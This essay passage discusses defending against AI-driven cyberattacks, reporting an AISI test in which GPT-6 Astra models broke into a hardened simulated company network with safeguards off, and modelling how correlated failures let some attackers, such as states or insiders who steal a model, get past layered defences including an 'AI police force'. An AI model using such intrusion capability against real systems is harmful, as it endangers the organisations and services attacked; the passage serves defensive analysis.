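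Formal verification is the most promising kind of hardening, because a better attacking AI can't find a flaw that doesn't exist. But each proof covers only what it states. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error might hold only if the program does one thing at a time and its input stays below a set size. The proof also wouldn't rule out the program sending private files to the wrong person, which programmers would have to specify and prove separately. They would also have to redo each proof whenever they changed the code it depends on.

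Proofs also don't cover how people set up and use computers. In December, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

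Hardening may still be useful despite this result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several things that made the attack easier. The models' safeguards were off, one important Windows protection was disabled, and no person or AI was responding to the intrusion. The builders had also set up a router incorrectly, which let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Experts had designed and reviewed the network but missed this mistake, which no proof about an individual program would have caught.

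After the test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to fix flaws within hours, keep tested backups, and take old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. It also wants them to be able to isolate infected machines while keeping essential services running, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. The centre acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

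### Three layers that each stop 90%

Suppose restricted access, hardened systems and an AI police force would each stop 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 attempts, would get past all three. Out of 1,000 attempts, the first two layers would stop 990, leaving the police to deal with 10.

If the three layers fail on exactly the same attempts, the second and third add nothing, and 1 in 10 gets through. Reality is probably somewhere between. Suppose that a small share of attempts can beat all three layers, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer still stops 90% overall:

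| Share of attempts that can beat all three layers | Attempts that succeed out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10 |
| 0.1% | 20 |
| 1% | 107 |
| 5% | 501 |
| 10% | 1,000 |

If only one attempt in 100 can beat every layer, more than ten times as many attempts succeed as we would predict by assuming that the layers fail independently. Improving a single layer would then help very little, because nearly all the successes come from the attempts that can beat every layer.

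A powerful government is the most obvious source of such attempts, because it can train its own model, may know of flaws that nobody has repaired, and can keep foreign police out of its data centres. An employee of a leading AI company might also get past several layers by stealing a model and the list of flaws it has found. The layers would stop most pranksters and many criminals, so a disproportionate share of the attempts that reached the AI police would come from the builders it was least able to handle.

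The layers could also share a technical weakness if they all rely on the same AI model. It would help to include protections that don't depend on AI judgement, such as a backup physically disconnected from the network, or a valve in a water plant that can only be opened by hand.
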